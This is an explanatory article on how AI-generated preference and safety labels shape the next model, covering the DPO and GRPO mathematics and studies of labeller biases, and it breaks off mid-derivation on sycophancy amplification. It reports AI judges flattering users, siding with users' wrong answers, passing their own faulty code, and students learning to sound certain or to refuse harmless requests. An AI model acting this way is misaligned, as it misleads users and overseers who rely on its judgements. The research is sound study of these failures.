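# LLM-generated labels in preference and safety training: how the labeller's biases reach the next model

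## How a model's judgements become training data for another model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. After this, it can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers teach it these behaviours in a second phase, called post-training, using sample answers and judgements about which of the model's own answers are better. Paid human annotators used to supply most of those judgements, but developers increasingly get them from other language models.

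The labeller is the model that judges, and the student is the model that learns from those judgements. The labeller can be a general-purpose language model following written instructions, or a reward model, which is a network that gives any answer a numerical score. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the judgements and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. The two are otherwise nearly the same. The training procedure doesn't distinguish a labeller's mistakes from its good judgements, so both reach the student in the same way.

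### From prompt to label

The process starts with a set of prompts. A starting model, which has usually already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training to imitate sample answers), produces two or more answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. Answer A is just the correct figure, "About 90 °C." Answer B gives the same figure, then adds two paragraphs on air pressure, a tip about cooking pasta and an offer of further help.

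Next the labeller receives the prompt and both answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave it a preamble describing the task, optional worked examples, the pair itself and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They then took the probabilities that the labeller assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescaled them to add up to one. The result, such as 0.3 for answer A and 0.7 for answer B, is a soft preference label, which becomes a hard label if the developer keeps only the winner. Because the order of the answers can sway the verdict, Lee and colleagues labelled every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results.

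*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline. An 8-billion-parameter model, prompted with a randomly drawn persona, wrote the user's side of each conversation and two candidate answers to its last turn. A different model, Qwen-3-32B, then judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decided which answer was labelled "chosen" and which "rejected". The pipeline produced about 105,000 labelled conversations for helpfulness and 110,000 for summarization, none of them judged by a human.

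### From label to student

To turn comparisons into something a training algorithm can use, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the chance of preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

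Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. For the boiling-water pair, a preference of 0.7 corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of B. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap between them.

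A reward model learns such scores from the whole set of labels. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. This favours features that account for many labels at once, and if long answers are chosen often enough, length can become one of them. Length will then raise an answer's score even on prompts that the labeller never judged.

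Reinforcement learning comes next. The student writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which the student π should make as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The left-hand term is the average reward of the student's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there for a practical reason. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it learned from, and a student free to go anywhere may settle on a single high-scoring reply. The objective has an exact solution:

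π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, ignoring all other answers. With β = 1, the student should pick B 61% of the time. With β = 0.5, it should pick B 78% of the time. The optimisation strength, λ = 1/β, is often easier to use because a larger λ means stronger optimisation away from the starting model.

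Real training only approximates this solution, because nobody can compute Z(x) over all possible answers. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was a way around that. They turned the solution inside out and expressed the reward through the student itself: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all labelled pairs:

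L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The loss falls when the student raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. Each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the student still ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model. On the boiling-water pair, DPO with the soft label and β = 0.5 ends at the same 78% for answer B. With a hard label, training on this pair alone would keep pushing that figure towards 100%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that DPO can overfit in this way when preferences are nearly deterministic, in effect ignoring the KL penalty.

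The two routes also differ in which answers are judged. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps producing new answers, which drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Lee and colleagues call the result a "stale" reward model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a cruder route, rejection sampling, which samples several answers, ranks them and fine-tunes the model on the best one as if a person had written it as an example. When a labeller does the ranking, its preferences enter the data as text for the model to imitate.

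### Scores, rubrics and verdicts

A labeller can also score answers individually instead of comparing them. Lee and colleagues also had a labeller rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each, rescaled the result to between −1 and 1, and used it directly as the reward. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the resulting student to the supervised baseline 74% of the time. They preferred it 60% of the time to a student trained through a reward model that used a labeller of the same size.

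Direct scores suit group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The student writes a whole group of answers to one prompt, 64 in the original experiments. Every answer gets a reward, and the algorithm then asks only how each compares with its siblings. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) has the formula in its usual form:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

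Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update. If a labeller scores four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 produce the same advantages because the division removes the scale. A labeller's slight preference therefore has as much effect as a strong one when nothing else separates the answers in the group. *DeepSeekMath* keeps a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* drops it.

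In mathematics, a simple program can often supply the reward by checking the final answer. Essays and research reports have no such answer to check, so developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives instructions for generating a rubric of seven to twenty weighted items. The weights range from 5 for essential facts to 1 or 2 for optional touches of style, and pitfalls have negative weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies the idea to research agents, models that search for sources and write reports. An LLM judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the weighted average makes up half of the GRPO reward. Format and citation quality contribute a fifth each, and tool use contributes the remaining tenth.

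*DR Tulu* (2025) argues for rubrics on the grounds that concrete items leave the judge less room for its own biases and give steadier scores from run to run. That seems right, since a judge that only has to decide whether a report names a particular scan has less room to reward a pleasant tone. But a model still has to judge whether the answer meets each item, and the rubric itself can be biased. In *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, the instructions to the analysing model include a sample diagnosis of a rubric that rewards verbosity and so produces long-winded answers.

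Safety labels differ in that they judge one prompt or one answer, often with a yes or no, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether an answer is a refusal. These labels can filter data before fine-tuning, decide which prompts get a refusal as their sample answer, or enter the reward. One of the sample rubric items in *AMARIS* gives three points to a model that "correctly identifies and refuses a harmful instruction". To award them, a labeller has to decide whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer refused it. If it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, it gives the student three points for refusing that request.

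### How developers came to use AI labels

The practice dates from 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant without any human labels for harm (*Constitutional AI*). A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful prompts, and the developers fine-tuned on the rewritten versions. A language model then compared pairs of answers, using one of 16 written principles drawn at random for each comparison. One principle told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the developers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model.

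Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than its counterparts trained on human labels. But models trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. When the labeller wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%, which made the student less extreme. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6, and capping the label at 60% reduces the gap to about 0.4.

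In 2023, Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models to compare AI labels with human labels on equal terms, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF student to the supervised baseline 71% of the time and preferred the RLHF student to it 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, 88% of RLAIF's answers were rated harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's. These averages over many prompts show that AI labels can be about as useful as human ones, but not that models learn the same things from both.

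Since then, developers have used model judgements for much more than the original preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the progression from cheap preference data to automated evaluation and then to rubric rewards for tasks without a checkable answer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had its model judge answers to open-ended questions by voting, then used those judgements to train the same model. The model averaged 87.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better of two answers, and 89.6 with voting. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) then described a dedicated generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it scores. Its prompt tells the model to add criteria of its own, weigh them and give a score from 1 to 10,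 as strictly as possible.

DeepSeek-V4, released in preview in 2026, builds on this. The technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) describes separate specialists for mathematics, code and agent tasks, each trained by fine-tuning and then GRPO, with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, notes that the generative reward model replaces the older kind that outputs only a number. Kili adds that it reduces the need for human annotation but doesn't remove it, because the reward model still depends on rubric-guided data. DeepSeek then merges the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities on them. Whatever a specialist picked up from the reward model can therefore pass through this further round of training into the model released to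 the public.

It is harder to establish how far other developers go. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still describes RLHF as the dominant method of alignment. NVIDIA's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed", even though anyone can download the model's weights. Outsiders can usually learn that a model labelled some of the data, but much less often which model it was, what instructions it was given or what share of the labels it supplied.

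The main reason for using AI labels is price. Banerjee and colleagues put a human preference label at about $1.30, a low estimate that counts only the annotators' pay. A synthetic pair cost them one cent for helpfulness and two for summarization, including writing the conversation and judging it. For the same money, student models trained on synthetic pairs scored at least as well as those trained on human labels, with another model as the judge. Bai and colleagues also wanted to be able to change the aims of training quickly by editing a page of principles, without collecting new human labels each time. They hoped that AI help would let people keep supervising models once the models can do things that people find hard to check.

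### Label noise and labelling bias

Suppose people split evenly between the two answers on boiling water, while the labeller picks the long one 70% of the time. Xia and colleagues call a labeller biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from the human one, as it does here. Their definition also covers a labeller that shares human preferences exactly but reverses one verdict in ten at random. If people prefer one answer 70 to 30, this labeller prefers it 66 to 34. The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but the same answer still scores higher, and an even split stays even. Such random errors are label noise. They slow learning, but a developer can compensate by collecting more labels.

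A labelling bias consistently favours or penalises a recognisable kind of answer, such as long ones, so collecting more labels does not reduce it. With 100 pairs like the invented one, a developer could measure how often the labeller prefers the long answer to within about five percentage points, and with 10,000 pairs to within half a point. Both estimates would centre on 70%, while people prefer the long answer 50% of the time. Adding a few human labels changes little. If people judge one pair in twenty, the combined rate is 69%.

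Repeated voting can amplify a labeller's bias, so that a moderate preference becomes a near-certainty in the training data. Voting does help against noise, and randomising the order of the answers lets a preference for whichever comes first cancel out. But if the labeller favours the longer answer with a probability of 0.7 on each independent vote, the majority of 32 votes will go to that answer more than 98% of the time.

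A consistent labeller is therefore not necessarily accurate. Banerjee and colleagues' labeller agreed with its own majority verdict in 91.9% of votes on helpfulness and 88.1% on summarization, but they warn against reading this as agreement with people. Two human annotators judged 50 comparisons for each task and agreed with each other on 80% and 60% of them, respectively. The model used as judge in the evaluation matched the individual annotators between 66% and 78% of the time. Figures like these do not show whether the disagreements are noise or bias. Disagreements on a quarter of the pairs could be scattered at random or occur almost entirely on pairs where one answer is much longer than the other.

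Human labels have both problems too. *DeepSeekMath* cites an error rate of about 20% in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions, and notes that current algorithms still treat the reward signal as fully reliable. Bai and colleagues traced the evasiveness of their earlier assistants to a bias among crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, probably because the instructions simply asked for the more harmless answer. But annotators differ, so some of their individual biases cancel out in a large pool. The 182,831 harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI* came from one feedback model at a time, and wording the question in sixteen ways can only partly substitute for a large pool of annotators.

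## Which systematic errors labellers make, and where the errors come from

Labellers acquire biases at several stages. A reward model learns from preference labels and can pick up any habits the annotators had. It also keeps some associations from its earlier training as an ordinary language model. A prompted labeller's judgements may also depend on how familiar each text is to it and on the format of the question. The remedy depends on the source of the bias. Better preference labels may do little to correct a bias the model had before preference training, and shuffling the answers only helps if the bias depends on their order.

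### Biases learned from preference data

Long answers often contain more information, so a labeller that cared only about content would still choose many of them. Counting how often the longer answer wins therefore doesn't show whether a labeller is biased towards length. To test for such biases, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. They tested five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

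The study started with 100 queries for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The labeller compared these two rewrites and never saw the original. Any small changes the rewriting model always makes therefore appear in both versions and can't explain the labeller's choice. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

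The four reward models were all trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork v0.2. They preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the verbose one in 60.1%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how often a model's choice differed from that of the human majority, which they call miscalibration. It exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance, and averaged 39.4% across the five features.

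The strongest preference, for structure, was not the worst error. Miscalibration on it was only about 15%, because people like lists too. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though frequently on different pairs. The prompted judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who replaces a reward model with a prompted judge may therefore exchange one bias for another.

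Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained jargon. On the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight regularities in the data into much stronger preferences.

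Part of this increase is arithmetic. Suppose structured answers win 65.5% of the time and nothing else distinguishes them. The Bradley-Terry model then gives structure a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A reward model that reproduced its training data perfectly would therefore favour the structured answer in 100% of otherwise equal pairs. The same would be true of jargon, although its bonus would be only 0.18. The percentages from the controlled pairs thus show how often a feature decides the comparison, but not how large its bonus is.

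When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained with added examples in which the biased answer loses, the preference for jargon and vagueness fell sharply. This supports the explanation that the data caused the bias, which the presence of the bias in the data does not prove on its own.

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a wordy correct one of about 480. An unbiased labeller should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against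 verbosity, showed the opposite pattern and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Developers can therefore no longer safely assume that labellers prefer long answers, and have to measure the direction of the bias for each model.

All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong in the same way, the models scored the one without the phrase higher. A student model trained on such scores learns to sound certain whether or not it is right. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, report that cues of confidence and verbosity also sway prompted judges, even when the summaries being compared are identical.

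Agreement with the user proved harder to separate from good judgement. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. This bias differs from a preference for flattery, because a wrong answer can score highest without complimenting the user. When the user suggested the correct answer, agreement ranged from 60% to almost 100%, so a labeller that ignored users' suggestions would also lose useful information.

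### Values inherited from the base model

In 2025, Christian and colleagues used reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Their follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), examines how general this difference is and where it comes from.

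The method, exhaustive token search, relies on a reward model's ability to score any answer. The researchers submit every token in the model's vocabulary as a one-word answer and rank the results. Because they test every token rather than a sample, they are certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers of that length. Christian and colleagues applied the method to ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then checked where 263 words that psychologists had classified as agency or communion ranked. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

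Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed in rankings for the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical convention. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The difference was relative, since both families ranked love and related words near the top.

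A second word list, of moral terms, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. This looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than like a value.

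Christian and colleagues then looked for the agency and communion difference in the language models themselves. It was already present in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the words, both after instruction tuning and in the original pretrained versions. They confirmed this with the algebra behind DPO. For any two models, the quantity

β log[π_Llama(y | x)/π_Gemma(y | x)]

is, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Because the ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, Christian and colleagues weighted it by how likely the models were to use each token. "Freedom" came first out of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" came last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

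Large amounts of preference data can reduce the difference. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. In a run with 77,000 pairs, the difference was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The choice of dataset mattered little, but the amount of data mattered, and about 100,000 pairs or more appeared necessary to overcome the difference. The synthetic helpfulness dataset of Banerjee and colleagues is only just that large.

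Two other results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which lean even further towards communion than Gemma-based ones, still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based model from another group showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. But that group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. The result therefore doesn't show that the gap would remain after 630,000 pairs of ordinary training.

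One-word answers are an artificial test. A labeller that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" may judge two paragraphs of tax advice the same way as one that doesn't. The bias should matter more where values are part of the question, such as when a user asks whether to take a promotion that means moving away from family. If a developer averages several reward models built on the same base, the shared bias will remain in the average.

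### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether choosing the model with the best benchmark score would reduce biases like these, as it would if they were a sign of a generally weak labeller. The study used 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. Sixteen of the 27 were dedicated reward models, and most of the others were trained with DPO.

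One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a short context and two continuations that fit it, one matching a stereotype and the other contradicting it. A widely used reward model, Skywork-8B, looked almost neutral overall, choosing the stereotype in 51% of pairs, because its biases on different topics nearly cancelled out. It chose the stereotypical continuation in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about professions, but the opposite one in 57% of pairs about race and 60% about religion. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none leaned the other way on either. On race, seven leaned each way.

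Benchmark scores predicted some of these biases but not others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Higher RewardBench scores went with higher accuracy on questions of safety, morality and ethics (0.80) and with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which was not statistically significant but gives no reason to expect higher-scoring models to avoid them better. RewardBench scores were unrelated to the size of the gender bias on WinoGender, a separate test that only swaps pronouns (−0.09).

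Even the correlations for race and religion came largely from differences between families of base models, and they disappeared within a family. Whether a reward model was built on Llama or Mistral therefore predicted its stereotypes better than its benchmark score did. This fits the finding on agency and communion, but families also differ in age and in the preference data that developers tend to use with them, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

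The results also depend on how the test is set up. ArmoRM-8B treated male and female pronouns almost equally on WinoGender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. InternLM2-7B was the best at avoiding stereotypes, but when the alternative to a stereotype was an irrelevant sentence, it chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. When the prompt explicitly told it to continue the text, that fell to about 13%, and its overall tendency to avoid stereotypes became a slight preference for them. Developers should therefore test a labeller with the prompt used in their own pipeline.

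### Self-preference and familiar text

When a labeller compares its own answer with another model's, it tends to favour its own. One explanation, proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), is that the labeller recognises its own writing. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 clearly preferred its own summaries in 30% of comparisons. After fine-tuning on 500 examples to recognise its own writing, it did so in 85%. But recognition can't be the only cause, because fine-tuning the model on length instead raised self-preference to 49% while leaving its ability to recognise itself unchanged at 27%.

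The other explanation is that models favour text that is familiar to them. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict each next word, as it usually can with its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that nearly all the tested models gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 showed a similar tendency, relative to human experts, when rating summaries. GPT-4's ratings also varied with how predictable the source article was, while the experts' ratings did not.

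If a labeller favours its own answers because it recognises them, a developer can avoid the problem by having a different model judge them. This will not be enough if the labeller favours them because they are familiar, since it will then also favour answers by related models and by anyone else who writes as it does.

Both explanations assume that the effect is real, but much of it may not be. A judge that gets a question wrong often cannot identify the error in its answer, and may then vote almost at random. Some of those votes go to its own answer and look like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these votes from self-preference by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and counting only the extra votes for the judge's own answer. In reproductions of four earlier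 studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

The remaining self-preference varied between models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave inferior answers an average probability of 50%, whether they were its own or another model's. The 32-billion-parameter version gave its own inferior answers 22%, which was 12 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers by other models. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but more of them were due to self-preference. Developers tend to use strong models as labellers, so the average of 89.6% may be too reassuring for them.

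In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges without showing them any model-written text. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then scored one another's sets without knowing who had chosen them. The researchers found no general self-preference after they controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same score. But describing a set as "your own selection" instead of the work of another language model raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had chosen it.

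A labelling pipeline can avoid this second effect by not telling the labeller who wrote an answer. The first result is only partly reassuring, because the experiment used ready-made story elements. These contain none of the model's own phrasing, so the experiment could not detect a preference for familiar phrasing.

Self-preference also appears when the correct verdict is a matter of fact. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They compared how often judges passed their own failed outputs with how often they passed those of unrelated models. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass their own, and judges often favoured outputs from models in the same family too. The bias was considerably stronger when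 judges compared two answers directly, which is how most preference labels are made.

The most extreme case was GPT-5, which was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as that of unrelated models. Both rates were low, because GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of the coding criteria. Some of the gap may not be favouritism, since a model that overlooks an error when writing code can easily overlook it again when checking. The cause matters little for training, because either way a student that resembles the labeller gets credit for the same mistakes the labeller makes.

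Reward models that only output a score can still reward a familiar style, even though they have no writing of their own to favour. Fein and colleagues measured this on 4,800 answers by various models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how predictable each answer was to that model and subtracted how predictable it typically was to the other nine. The difference measures how closely the answer resembles that model's style. They then compared this difference with the scores from their five reward models.

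The correlations between style and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Squaring these values suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. Some styles earned higher scores and others lower ones. Part of this difference may be deserved, because a model with a recognisable style may also write better or worse answers. The study cannot completely separate style from quality, and Fein and colleagues found no simple way to remove the effect of style from the reward models.

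### Dialects

If labellers favour predictable text, they should penalise dialects that are rare in their training data, such as African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that all nine base models tested were worse at predicting reasoning problems in this dialect than the same problems in standard American English. Tests of reward models, however, have had mixed results.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used fixed rules to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into African American English. They had 17 reward models choose between the answers in both versions. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on average in African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model scored a refusal higher when the user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but scored the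 answer that gave the PIN away higher when the exchange was in African American English.

The models also scored the standard English version of an answer higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. But rule-based translation can sound artificial, and the models may have been penalising that. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English and two showed no significant preference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, unlike the material reward models usually score. There is good evidence that the models are less accurate on translated text, but not that they generally score the dialect lower when people write it.

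Elle tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same. Eight showed a significant difference in scores, but its direction depended on the task. Scores were higher with standard English for problems about algorithms and with African American English for logic and planning. All the effects were small, and they would have little direct influence on training. A labeller compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus or penalty for the prompt's dialect applies to both answers and cancels out. Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the answers instead, and a bonus or penalty for that can still change which answer the labeller prefers.

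Elle also scored single tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in standard English, such as "Calculate". The same was true for Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Reward models therefore do not give dialect words lower scores wherever they occur. The result is weak evidence about how they score whole answers, because neither "wanna" nor "Calculate" is a sensible reply to the question.

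Prompted labellers may have a similar bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight language models systematically favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English. The study used real posts, and grammatical features triggered the preference most strongly. A student that learned from such a labeller would tend to answer every user in standard English. Whether this is an error depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. But worse judgement about which answer is helpful or safe is an error regardless of which dialect users prefer.

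### Why shuffling removes position bias but not the others

Many prompted labellers favour an answer because it comes first or last. Suppose a labeller adds 1 to the score of whichever answer it reads first. It will then choose the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. If the developer randomises the order, each answer comes first half the time, so each wins half the time.

Position bias still adds noise to the labels. If people prefer one answer 70 to 30, the labeller will choose that answer 86% of the time when it comes first and 46% when it comes second. The average is 66%, the same as if the labeller had reversed one verdict in ten at random.

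A bonus of 1 for the longer answer stays with that answer when the order changes. The longer answer wins 73% of the time in either order, so shuffling doesn't remove the bias. The same applies to a bonus for a confident tone, a familiar style or a word like "Freedom".

Position within the text can affect a reward model's scores even when the model scores one answer at a time and so has no first or second answer to favour. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around in multiple-choice questions and found that this changed the results of all five reward models, by between 2% and 28%. Shuffling the two candidate answers would not help, so the developer would have to shuffle the options inside the question.

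## How optimisation enlarges a small labelling bias

Many labelling biases are small and would do little damage if the student only copied them in the same proportions, but training can enlarge them. It pushes the student towards whatever scores well, so when answers with some irrelevant trait score slightly higher than the rest, stronger training pushes the student further towards those answers. A labeller that picks such answers 60% of the time can produce a student that writes them 94% of the time.

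In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation enlarges a small labelling bias. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but most of their results hold for any trait an answer can have.

### The condition for growth

Take a single prompt and a trait that some answers to it have, such as ending with an offer of further help. At the exact solution of the training objective, with reward r and optimisation strength λ, the student's probability for each answer is the starting model's times exp(λr)/Z. Here Z is the average of exp(λr) over the starting model's answers. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it. Shapira and colleagues show that

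share after training − share before training = Cov(g, exp(λr)) / Z

The covariance runs over the starting model's answers, and it is positive if exp(λr) is higher on average for answers with the trait. Because Z is always positive, the trait becomes more frequent exactly when this covariance is positive. (The paper writes β for λ, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation, contrary to the usual convention.)

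For a trait that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training multiplies the odds of the trait, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀, where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, m₁ is the average of exp(λr) over answers with the trait, and m₀ is the same average over answers without it.

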